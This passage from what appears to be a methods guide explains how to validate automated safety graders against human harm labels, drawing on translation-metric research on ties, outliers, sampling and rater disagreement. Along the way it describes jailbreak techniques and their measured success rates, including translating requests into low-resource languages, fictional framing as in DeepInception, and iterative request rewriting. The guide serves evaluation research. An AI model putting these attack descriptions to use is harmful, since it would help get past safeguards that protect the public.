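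SPA does not measure the absolute level of harm. A grader that doubled every model's harm rate would keep all the models in order and could still score close to 1. SPA is also insensitive to the size of a gap once the gap is clearly significant. With 5,000 prompts per model, a gap of 3 points and a gap of 30 can both have p-values near 0, so a grader that reported a gap of 3 where people found 30 would score almost as high as one that reported 30. This is why outliers have so little influence on SPA, but it also makes SPA the wrong statistic for a developer who wants to know how much safer a new model is, and who would need to compare the differences in harm rate directly.

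A team that plans to combine a grader with human labels needs a different statistic. Gao and colleagues average the *r*² described earlier, which estimates the fraction of human labels saved, over all pairs of systems. They call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. The ratio does not measure agreement, because squaring the correlation removes its sign. A grader that reliably preferred the worse response could still save a lot of labelling, as long as there were some human labels to show that its preferences were reversed.

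### Ties between single outputs

Two outputs often get the same score, though two models rarely have exactly the same average. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that people had given both translations the same score in up to 53% of the pairs in a data set, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Versions of Kendall's τ treat these ties differently, so the choice of version can change which metric looks best.

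IWSLT uses a version called τ-b for single translations. It divides the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of reversed pairs by

√[(pairs not tied for humans) × (pairs not tied for the metric)]

If every output for an input has the same human score, the correlation is zero divided by zero, and the usual remedy is to leave that input out of the average. This would badly distort the evaluation of a safety grader. Well-trained models respond harmlessly to most prompts, so most prompts would be dropped, along with every false alarm the grader raised on them. Such false alarms reversed the order of models X and Y in the earlier example. Deutsch and colleagues also point out that metric developers can exploit this remedy. If a metric gives all the outputs for a difficult input the same score, its correlation there is undefined, and the input no longer counts against it.

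An alternative is the pairwise accuracy that WMT used for its item-level results in 2025, which gives credit for ties and includes every pair in the total. Many metrics produce scores with several decimal places and would almost never predict a tie, so the procedure also treats two outputs as tied when their scores differ by less than a threshold. For each metric, it chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

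The weakness is that a metric can get much of its score from ties alone. A metric that rated every pair as tied would have scored 0.534 on the data that Deutsch and colleagues used. The problem is much worse with harm labels. Models X and Y, for example, have true harm rates of 5% and 10%. If harm and grading mistakes occur independently on the two models, people would give both responses the same label on 86% of prompts.

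| Grader | Agrees with people, all prompts | Agrees with people, prompts where only one response is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls everything harmless | 86% | 0% |
| Grader 1 (ranks X and Y correctly) | 79% | 63% |
| Grader 2 (ranks X and Y wrongly) | 89% | 85% |

Across all prompts, Grader 1 scores lower than a grader that never flags anything. Scoring the prompts on which people saw a difference separately shows that the grader that never flags anything is useless. Deutsch and colleagues similarly treat ties separately, reporting precision and recall for them. But neither column shows that Grader 2 puts the models in the wrong order, and no item-level average of this kind will. Detecting that error requires comparing the models' rates.

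For yes-or-no labels on single outputs, WMT (2026) chose the Matthews correlation coefficient for its new task of detecting error-free translations, because one label would probably be much more common than the other. If TP and TN are the numbers of correctly flagged and correctly unflagged outputs, and FP and FN are the false alarms and misses, the coefficient is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

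The Matthews correlation coefficient is Pearson's correlation applied to labels of 0 and 1. For the grader in the earlier example, which caught 6 of 10 harmful responses and raised 4 false alarms among 90 harmless ones, the coefficient is (6 × 86 − 4 × 4) / 900, or about 0.56. That equals the grader's kappa, because the people and the grader flagged the same number of responses. WMT planned a baseline that labels every translation as containing errors. For that baseline, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which analysts conventionally count as 0. A safety grader that calls everything harmless also gets 0, even if it agrees with people on 99% of outputs.

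The Matthews correlation still depends on the cut-off that turns a severity score into a label. Researchers often avoid choosing one by reporting the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. But the area can hide important differences between graders. Garland and Berger show two translation graders with similar curves and areas, even though one reaches a higher peak Matthews correlation and the other has a wider range of good cut-offs. A team that plans to use a single cut-off should therefore report the Matthews correlation at that cut-off and at a few values on either side.

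## Choosing the models and outputs to be rated

In the six-model example, removing model F, which has a harm rate of 40%, lowers Pearson's correlation from 0.99 to 0.14 and pairwise accuracy from 10/15 to 5/10, even though the grader and its labels haven't changed. The choice of responses for people to read can matter just as much.

### Outliers

In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found the same effect in WMT's 2019 data. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with its source text, had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores across 22 English-to-German systems, but −0.01 without two outlying systems. BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. In random samples of ten of the 22 systems, every metric the researchers examined had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the sample included the most extreme outlier.

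Removing an outlier can also hide a serious mistake. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one bad system, and its correlation with human scores was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it. A team should therefore report agreement both with and without outliers.

The rule that Mathur and colleagues used to find outliers considers only the human scores. A system on which people and the metric disagree is evidence about the metric, so it should stay in. With human harm rates *h*, the rule is

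MAD = 1.483 × median(|h − median(h)|)

z = (h − median(h)) / MAD

and the team removes any model whose *z* is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Medians are useful here because an outlier barely moves them. In the six-model example, the median harm rate is 5.5%, the median distance from it is 2 points, and the MAD is about 3. Model F has a *z* of 11.6, while no other model is beyond 1.2. The rule breaks down if more than half of the models have the same harm rate, such as zero, because the MAD is then zero too.

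Part of the drop in correlation after removing an outlier occurs because the remaining models are less spread out. If a grader's harm rates were typically off by 2 points, at random, on every model, its correlation would be about 0.99 on models spread out like the original six and 0.71 on models spread out like the five without F. The errors are much smaller than F's distance from the other five models, but as large as the typical differences among those five.

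Four similar systems are probably too few to show whether a metric fails on good systems. In 2019, WMT's organisers found that for seven of 18 language pairs, correlations with human ratings shrank as they kept only the better systems, and fell to around zero or below for the best four. Mathur and colleagues then computed the correlation for each group of four neighbouring systems, from the bottom of the ranking to the top. For German to English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth. Swapping one system reversed the correlation, so the 2019 results for the best four are weak evidence that metrics fail on good systems. A negative correlation among a team's four safest models would be equally weak evidence that its grader fails on safe models.

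### Pairs that are close together

Whether model F belongs in the validation depends on what the team will use the grader for. If the team will only compare successive versions of a well-trained model, including F makes the grader's task look easier than it will be.

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) studied this problem for metrics that score summaries, using two data sets with 16 and 25 summarisation systems. Over all pairs of systems, the word-matching metric ROUGE had a Kendall's τ of 0.45 on one data set and 0.73 on the other. New systems in published papers typically beat older ones by about 0.5 ROUGE points, so Deutsch et al. recalculated τ using only pairs that ROUGE scored within 0.5 points of each other. It fell to 0.08 and 0. For BERTScore, a newer metric, τ fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the closest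 fifth of pairs in the smaller data set. These are rough estimates, because that fifth contains only 24 pairs and human ratings are least reliable when systems are close.

They recommend reporting agreement separately for different sizes of gap, and safety teams should do the same. For the six models, it looks like this:

| Gap between the two graded harm rates | Pairs | Ordered as people ordered them |
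| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 4 | 1 |
| 2 points | 3 | 2 |
| 3 or 4 points | 3 | 2 |
| 37 to 41 points | 5 | 5 |

A developer whose grader shows a 2-point improvement can see that the validation offers little support for it. The table also has no pairs with gaps between 4 and 37 points, so the grader's reliability in that range is unknown. Sorting pairs by the grader's gap is better than sorting them by the human gap, because the developer will have only the grader's gap in everyday use.

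Deutsch and colleagues also used the metrics' scores on all 11,490 test documents, as researchers normally do, instead of only the 100 whose summaries people had judged. This narrowed the confidence intervals for agreement by 51% on one data set and 16% on the other. A safety team can likewise have people label 200 responses per model and let the grader label all 5,000. This doesn't work for soft pairwise accuracy, which needs the human and grader p-values to come from the same responses. The human harm rates remain as noisy as before, so some disagreements will be due to the small human sample.

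### What to count as a system

A validation should include the same kind of systems that the team will use the grader to rank, whether those are models or attacks. If two graders agree on how to rank models, that is poor evidence that they will agree on how to rank attacks, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and graded the responses in several ways. One grader counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Another was a Qwen3 model that followed a published rubric. By average success rate, these two graders ordered all three pairs of models the same way, but only 7 of the 28 pairs of attacks. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong had the highest success rate of any attack according to the refusal check (96.0%) and the lowest according to Qwen3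 (2.7%). In 31 of 50 responses that Nguyen and colleagues read, the model had only translated the request back into English.

An attack also counts as one system only if its number of tries is fixed. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, against 32% for DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story. But the rewriting attack could produce up to 25 responses per request, and DeepInception only one. When both were limited to five, the rewriting attack succeeded 16% of the time and DeepInception 66%. Part of the rewriting attack's drop may be because it also ran one search instead of five.

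If each combination of model and attack counts as a system, it is more useful to compare systems that share a model or an attack than to compare every pair. Three models and eight attacks make 24 systems and 276 pairs, but 168 of those pairs differ in both model and attack, and few decisions depend on whether attack 1 on model A beats attack 2 on model B. It is also more useful to report the results for attacks on the same model separately from those for models under the same attack.

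Using several checkpoints of one model can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a team validates its grader on five checkpoints of one model and five of another, which gives 45 pairs. If the grader raises extra false alarms on the first model's style, it will probably do so on all five of that model's checkpoints. It could then misrank all 25 pairs that compare the two models, so those pairs are closer to one piece of evidence than to 25. The other 20 pairs would not reveal the problem, because the extra false alarms affect both checkpoints in each pair about equally. Those 20 pairs are still the right ones for a team that only compares its own checkpoints. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) similarly note that ten working jailbreaks that are all minor variations of one technique amount to a single idea.

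### StrongREJECT and the ranking of attacks

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether graders rank attacks as people do. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they argued that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates produce useless answers. Their grader, StrongREJECT, gives refusals a zero and scores other responses by how specific and convincing they are. One version prompts a language model with a rubric, and the other is a small model trained on the first version's scores.

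Each response's human rating is the median of five people's scores, from 1 to 5, for how much it would help someone with a harmful goal. The 1,361 rated responses cover 17 attacks and 60 prompts. The table compares several graders with the human ratings. It shows the average error per response, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column gives Spearman's correlation for the ranking of the 17 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

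| Grader | Average error | Ranking of attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | 0.077 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, trained model | 0.084 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 0.197 | −0.10 |
| Judge prompt from the PAIR attack | 0.205 | 0.25 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.580 | −0.39 |

The search for refusal phrases ranked attacks partly in reverse order. Souly and colleagues found that the attacks best at preventing refusals also tended to make the models' answers worse, which is a likely reason. The moderation filter had a slightly smaller average error than the PAIR judge but was worse at ranking. It rarely flagged anything, and most responses were harmless.

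The ranking result is good evidence for StrongREJECT, but it comes from few ratings. Few of the attacks worked on the three safety-trained models, so the researchers added Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety training. When the $2,500 budget ran out, the raters had covered all 17 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Dolphin but only nine on Llama 2 and four on GPT-4, with about 29 responses per combination of attack and model. StrongREJECT's correlation also stayed above 0.84 on Dolphin alone and when the researchers pooled the models. The pooled figures are less convincing because an attack's average then depends partly on which models it had ratings for, which affects both the human and graded averages.

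Later results are mixed on how well the rubric works with other language models. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports average errors of 0.24 to 0.39 with three newer models on StrongREJECT's own human labels, which is worse than the moderation filter's error in the original study. But average error is a poor measure here because only 21% of the responses were successful attacks, so a grader can do well by rarely flagging anything. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found the rubric much more reliable with yet another model. It ranked second of six graders and agreed with people on 89.5% of responses in one data set and 93.0% in another. Both studies tested single responses, so neither shows whether the rubric's ranking of attacks would still match the human ranking. A team that changes the model behind its grader should repeat the validation.

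### Which responses people should read

People should rate every model's responses to the same prompts, because otherwise one model may get easier prompts than another. This means the team can cover fewer different prompts. With 1,000 ratings and five models, it can cover only 200.

Human raters should also read responses that the grader did not flag. One study, discussed later, had people rate only flagged responses, which cannot show how much harm a grader misses. But when harm is rare, a random sample contains little of it. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues faced this problem in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), where they validated language models that look for flaws in AI benchmarks. They wanted about 100 confirmed flaws to estimate the true positive rate. If 10% of transcripts had a flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts.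 Instead, they aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, and still found it hard to reach 100 confirmed flaws.

A sample like this needs weighting. Take Grader 1 and model X from earlier, with a harm rate of 5%, a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. Out of 10,000 responses, the grader flags 1,300. If people read 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses, they should expect to find:

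| | Harmful | Harmless | Each response stands for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 flagged | 54 | 146 | 6.5 responses |
| 200 unflagged | 3.4 | 196.6 | 43.5 responses |

The raw counts give a true positive rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 43%, both far too high. Multiplying each count by the number in the last column corrects the rates to 70% and 10%.

Timm and colleagues balanced flagged and unflagged responses for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but drew 100 responses each at random for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, where attacks rarely worked. Because the sampling differed and they calculated error rates from raw counts, the false positive rates for the first two models (3.0% and 4.6%) can't be compared with those for the other two (0% and 2.0%). Human raters confirmed no successful attacks in the random samples, so the grader's miss rate on those two models is unknown.

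Oversampling the responses a grader flags is a good way to study its false alarms but a poor way to find the harmful responses it missed, even after weighting removes the bias. In the example with Grader 1, the balanced sample estimates the false positive rate with a standard error of about 0.4 points, compared with 1.5 for 400 random responses. For the true positive rate, the standard error is about 11 points, slightly worse than the 10 for random sampling, because the estimate depends on three or four missed harmful responses, each weighted to represent 43.5 responses.

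Finding misses requires other evidence of which unflagged responses are harmful, such as a second grader's score. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that the ideal sample would concentrate on the grader's mistakes, but finding those requires the labels that the team is trying to collect. Pinterest roughly approximates this sample when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how its analysts use a separate model's risk scores to sample suspicious items more often, then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Every item has some chance of selection, because weighting cannot recover a kind of harm that the sample excludes. The analysts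 also track the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 400 responses above, it is about 258.

The mix of responses can also affect how raters judge them. Epping and Caplin (2026) report in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that people miss more positive cases when these are rare, and that feedback with a more even mix of cases reduces the misses. Raters who see a random sample may overlook harm they would have caught in a balanced one, and weighting cannot correct for these misses.

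Leaving out refusals also changes the result. One of the data sets that Mu used contains no refusals. On that data set, the JailbreakBench grader agreed with people on 85.5% of responses, but people considered only 64.7% of the responses it flagged to be successful attacks. A sample without refusals tests difficult cases well, but the error rates measured on it do not apply to a model that mostly refuses.

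WMT25 also focused human rating on informative cases. Lavie and colleagues took source texts that software had picked as hard to translate and used chrF to find the half on which the systems' translations differed most. People rated only that half, which exaggerates the differences between systems. If the systems were equally good on all the discarded texts, the gaps between their average scores would be twice as large as on the full set. Selecting texts with chrF may also have helped chrF itself, which did surprisingly well at the item level that year.

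A team could choose prompts on which its grader gives different models different labels. Differences in wording would be a bad basis for the choice, because two refusals can share few words and be equally harmless. Choosing only these prompts would leave out every prompt on which the grader missed harm from all the models, so the team should add some randomly chosen prompts and weight the results. Without the weighting, the results would overestimate harm rates in ordinary use, since most of the prompts on which every model behaved well would be missing.

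## Collecting the human ratings

Human labels come from particular people following particular instructions. In translation research, replacing the people was enough to change which metrics looked best.

### When experts rated the translations again

In 2020, WMT's ratings for Chinese to English came from crowd workers, who compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese source. For English to German, they came from a mix of researchers and translators. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) had professional translators rate the best systems' output again, along with several human translations, for a total of ten "systems" per language pair. Six professionals per pair marked and classified errors, with three of them rating each translation. They did not know which system had produced a translation, and each saw the systems in a different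 random order.

The new ratings differed from WMT's in both the raters and the method. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers also had crowd workers and a second group of professionals score the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6. The table shows how many pairs of systems each set of ratings ranked in the same order as the experts' error marking.

| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
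| --- | --- | --- |
| WMT's original ratings | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45, with one tie |

The professionals produced almost the same ranking with either method, so the raters mattered much more than the scale. Part of the crowd's disadvantage may be noise, because each translation got one crowd rating and three professional ones. But some errors look systematic. One of the German "systems" was a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as possible. WMT's raters ranked it last of ten, the crowd workers ranked it fifth, and the professionals ranked it third, behind only the other two human translations. Freitag and colleagues think untrained raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

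The choice of raters also changed how good the metrics looked. For Chinese to English, old metrics such as BLEU and chrF had an average Kendall's τ of 0.51 with WMT's ratings, well above the average of 0.31 for all metrics. Against the experts' ratings, the old metrics' average fell to 0.34 and the overall average rose to 0.44. With so few systems, most of the Chinese to English correlations were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence about any one metric. More worryingly, almost every metric agreed with the experts better than WMT's own human ratings did. WMT's validation had therefore penalised metrics for disagreeing with raters who were less accurate than the metrics.

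Experts also differ in strictness. For Chinese to English, the strictest professional gave 1.8 times as many error points as the most lenient. This had little effect on the ranking because each rater scored all ten systems on the same documents. If a safety team gives model X's responses to one rater and model Y's to another, the model with the stricter rater will look less safe than it would have with the other rater.

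Spreading the ratings widely also helps. With a budget of 900 ratings per system, Freitag and colleagues got more accurate rankings by rating three sentences in each of many documents than by rating longer stretches of fewer documents. For safety graders, the equivalent is to have people read a few responses to each of many prompts.

### Marking errors before giving a score

The experts used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator reads a translation in context and highlights each error, up to five per segment. For each error, the annotator chooses a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add 0.1 and text too garbled to analyse adds 25. The segment's score is the average total across its annotators. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and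 chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart.

MQM is slow and needs trained annotators. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a lighter scheme, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation*. Annotators highlight errors and label each one major or minor, but don't assign MQM's error categories. They then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still on the screen. They use a special tag for anything the translation has left out.

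The researchers tested ESA on 13 English-to-German translations of the same texts, one of them by a person. ESA and a new round of MQM each ranked 94.9% of the 78 pairs of translations in the same order as an earlier MQM study. ESA took about a third less time, and its annotators were translators or bilingual speakers with no MQM training. The annotators' overall scores also ranked the systems better than scores calculated by a formula from the errors they marked. One weakness of the formula is that it adds up errors, so a text twice as long gets about twice the penalty.

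In the same experiment, the earlier MQM team had marked 3.37 errors per segment and the new team marked 0.53. The two teams still ranked 74 of the 78 pairs in the same order. Replacing a safety team's raters could similarly change every model's harm rate while leaving the order of the models mostly intact.

The newest version is contrastive ESA, the side-by-side scheme that WMT adopted in 2026. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) also limited scores to steps of 5 and described what each range means. For example, a score of 25 to 40 means the translation needs a major rewrite. The paper compared showing one, two, three or four translations at a time, using nine English-to-Japanese systems and a human translation. With three, annotators took 54 seconds per segment instead of 78, and two annotators' scores differed by 17 points on average instead of 20. The human translation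 ranked fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three.

The drawback is that neighbouring translations can influence a score. A stronger translation on the screen lowered a score by about half a point on average, which is small compared with most differences between the systems. The effect could be larger for harm ratings, since a vague answer about explosives may seem harmless beside a detailed one. Choosing at random which models appear together, as Zouhar and colleagues did, stops this from consistently favouring one model.

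### A version for harmful responses

A safety team could adapt ESA as follows:

1. The rater reads the request and the response, and highlights each passage that could help someone cause harm. A separate tag marks a harmful omission, such as a missing warning about a drug interaction.
2. The rater calls each passage major if it gives help that the person would otherwise struggle to get, and minor if it is improper but adds little.
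3. The rater scores the whole response from 0 to 100, using written descriptions of the ranges.

For requests for dangerous instructions, the descriptions might be:

| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | A refusal, or an answer with nothing harmful in it |
| 5 to 20 | General information that is easy to find elsewhere |
| 25 to 40 | Relevant details, but with gaps or mistakes that would defeat the plan |
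| 45 to 60 | Real help, though the person would need some expertise to use it |
| 65 to 100 | Instructions that are correct and complete enough to follow |

If the team needs yes-or-no labels, it should choose the cut-off before anyone compares the labels with the grader's. The overall score matters even more for safety than for translation, because a response's harm is not simply the sum of the harm in its parts. One correct synthesis step can be worse than ten rude remarks, and a response can be dangerous as a whole even if each sentence is harmless. The highlighted passages are still useful, because they show whether the grader missed a passage or read it and judged it differently.

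The team should also test the raters. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words and had annotators score both versions. The ESA annotators scored the original higher 86% of the time. The team could remove the crucial step from a harmful response and check that the raters' scores fall.

This scheme takes more work than ticking "safe" or "unsafe", and a team should try it on a small sample first. *Pearmut*, the annotation tool that WMT uses, already supports contrastive ESA. The paper on the tool, *Pearmut* (2026), warns that improvised and poorly documented rating schemes add noise and make a study impossible to audit.

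### Who rates, what they see and what they judge

Experts are worth their cost when harm depends on whether the response is correct, as with instructions for making a toxin. The ESA results suggest that a good procedure can replace training raters in a rating scheme, but those raters still knew both languages. For insults or harassment, technical expertise matters less than whether the raters include people the response might hurt.

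Raters should not know which model wrote a response, which attack produced it or how the grader labelled it. A rater who expects a certain model to be careful may read its responses more generously.

Raters usually need to see the request, because "heat it gently for two hours" could be about soup or explosives. Similarly, under MQM's instructions, a translation that looks doubtful alone but is fine in its document does not count as an error. However, the full text of a jailbreak would reveal the attack, and an elaborate fictional frame might make the response seem more or less harmful. A reasonable compromise is to show raters the plain request behind the attack, and to have people rate a small sample with the full prompt to see whether their labels change. The grader should get the same information as the raters, because otherwise some disagreements will only reflect differences in what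 they saw.

The rubric also has to specify whether "harmful" means that the model was willing to help or that its answer would actually help, because the two criteria can rank models differently. A weak model might try to explain how to make a nerve agent but get the chemistry wrong, while a more capable model might refuse nine times and give a working answer the tenth. A developer checking whether safety training worked may care most about willingness, but someone estimating the danger to the public needs to know whether the answers would work. The Zulu and Hmong requests that Nguyen and colleagues tested show how much the two can differ, since the models often did not refuse but only translated the request. Asking raters a separate question about each avoids the problem.

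A study by the National Research Council of Canada and Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, shows that a single label can hide differences in how well graders agree on separate safety criteria. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models answer six yes-or-no questions about each response. One set of 300 responses concerned financial advice, hiring decisions and similar matters, and another 56 concerned violence, crime and other obvious harms. The table gives the models' agreement for English as Krippendorff's α, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters.

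| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The graders agreed about the safety of advice responses no more than chance would predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other graders mostly accepted them. This is a disagreement about policy, which a yes-or-no safety label does not show. A separate question about warnings would not have been enough either, because the graders also disagreed about those.

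The study had no human labels, so we cannot tell from it which graders were right, and human raters might have agreed with each other more than the graders did. But its results are a good reason to split the rubric into separate questions and report agreement for each question and type of harm. A grader that reliably detects refusals may be poor at recognising bad financial advice.

### Pooled labels can flatter a grader

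Teams often combine several raters' labels into one by taking the majority or the median, and then discard the originals. This can make a grader look as good as a person when it is not. Suppose three people each label 80% of responses correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 68% of responses. A grader that is also right 80% of the time will agree with the majority of the three on 74%, because the majority is right more often than any one rater. The grader appears to beat the humans, although it is only as accurate as each of them.

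*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in studies of graders for software tasks. In one study, six volunteers rated how well 400 notes by programmers explained why they had changed their code. GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.75, while the volunteers' agreement with one another was 0.69 (both are Krippendorff's α). But when each volunteer was compared with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.78, so GPT-4 was slightly worse than a person.

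The problem is harder to avoid on disputed items. On code summaries that all three raters had scored differently, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating for how well the summary covered the code was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with one another was about zero. He and colleagues then put a human rater in the grader's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed. The human had a similar lead. Selecting items because certain raters disagree guarantees low agreement among those raters, so anyone who took no part in the selection will look better by comparison. A safety team will see the same false advantage if it tests its grader on "hard cases" chosen because its raters disagreed.

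The newer graders Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the graders in the original studies. None of this work concerned harm, but the arithmetic applies to any pooled label. He and colleagues recommend publishing each rater's scores and reporting agreement separately for disputed and undisputed items. Comparing the grader with one person at a time also gives a fairer human ceiling.

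### When careful raters disagree

Some disagreement would remain even if every rater were careful. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and gave the truncated conversations to four models. A response counted as appropriate if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the 200 responses without knowing which model wrote them or how the graders had labelled them.

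| Rater or grader | Share called appropriate |
| --- | --- |
| Stricter clinician | 0.52 |
| Afrasyab | 0.54 |
| More lenient clinician | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 |

All four graders were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. If the study had used only one clinician, it would have found either that all the graders were too lenient or that most were about right, depending on the clinician. Even when all four graders called a response appropriate, the stricter clinician sometimes disagreed, rejecting eight of 31 such responses.

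Afrasyab suggests that both clinicians may have been right by their own standards. One may have wanted the model to ask questions before giving any advice, while the other accepted conditional advice with a clear warning. If so, the rubric needs to specify which behaviour is better, because adding raters would not resolve the disagreement.

Part of the trouble came from the task. The 50 responses came from 33 different prompts, 14 of which were still answerable after the cut. Seven were administrative or rewriting jobs, where it made little sense to express medical uncertainty. These flaws do not explain the graders' leniency, because the graders were more lenient on the valid clinical prompts. But the human sample, with only 12 or 13 responses per model, was too small to show whether the clinicians and graders would rank the models alike.

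The choice of grader did affect the ranking. When GPT-5.5 graded alone, it rated 14% of its own responses as overconfident, the second-lowest rate of the four models. The other three graders put the figure at 30%, close to the highest.

Raters' backgrounds can also affect their ratings. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a collection of chatbot conversations built to study this. Many people rated each conversation, and the data include the full distribution of their votes and each rater's age, gender and racial or ethnic group. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier studies found a rater's moral values or individual rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do, though they are expensive to measure. Its own analysis found that culture affected ratings even in data sets not designed to provoke cultural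 disagreement.

One response is to recruit local raters and ask a narrower question. The raters for *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, decide whether a response enables harm in a particular country's legal and social context. They can answer "unsure", and they judge cultural appropriateness separately, so an offensive answer is not automatically counted as dangerous. Recruitment can still confound comparisons between languages. For Korea, a vendor's annotators rated the responses to English prompts, while nine of the project's own researchers rated those to Korean prompts, so a difference in ratings between the two languages could partly reflect a difference between the two groups of raters.

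A team can find out how much disagreement comes from carelessness by giving raters some responses twice. When Zouhar and colleagues did this with three translations on the screen, an annotator's two scores for the same translation differed by 10.5 points on average, compared with 17.0 for two different annotators. Inconsistency therefore explains only part of the disagreement between annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to study the remaining differences by training a small interpretable model to predict each annotator's labels and comparing what drives the predictions. A simpler approach is to ask raters who disagree to explain their ratings, and to rewrite the rubric where they read it differently.

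Any remaining disagreement belongs in the results. The team can calculate each model's harm rate separately from the strict and the lenient raters' labels, then compare the grader's ranking of the models with both human rankings. If the two human rankings match, the disagreement about where harm begins does not affect the choice of the safer model, though it still affects the reported harm rate. If they differ, the team has to decide which definition of harm suits its purpose, preferably before it knows which ranking is closer to the grader's.

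## How certain the agreement is, and whether one grader beats another

Suppose a grader's harm rates correlate at 0.90 with the human ones across eight models. That correlation depends on which prompts and models the team used. Other prompts would have given slightly different harm rates, and the models the team may later want to compare could include one that the grader badly misjudges.

### How little a few models can prove

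The quickest interval for a Pearson correlation comes from the Fisher transformation. With *n* models, the 95% interval is approximately

tanh(arctanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

For r = 0.90 and eight models, this gives an interval of 0.53 to 0.98. The interval is only a rough guide because the formula assumes that scores are normally distributed, and harm rates rarely are, especially when the set includes an outlying model.

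For rankings, the probability of agreement by chance can be calculated exactly. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a grader that guessed at random would get the order completely right 1 time in 24, or 4.2%. It would get the order right, or wrong only by one swap of neighbouring models, 4 times in 24, or 17%. So with four models, only a perfect order has less than a 5% chance of being equalled or beaten by guessing.

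| Models | 95% interval for r = 0.90 | Pairs | Most reversed pairs with a chance probability below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −0.45 to 1.00 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 15 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 28 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 45 | 12 |
| 15 | 0.72 to 0.97 | 105 | 35 |

The grader in the earlier six-model example reversed five of 15 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well 23% of the time. Wei recommends at least five systems for this reason, but a grader ranking ten models could put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order and still pass a test against chance.

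### Redrawing prompts, models or both

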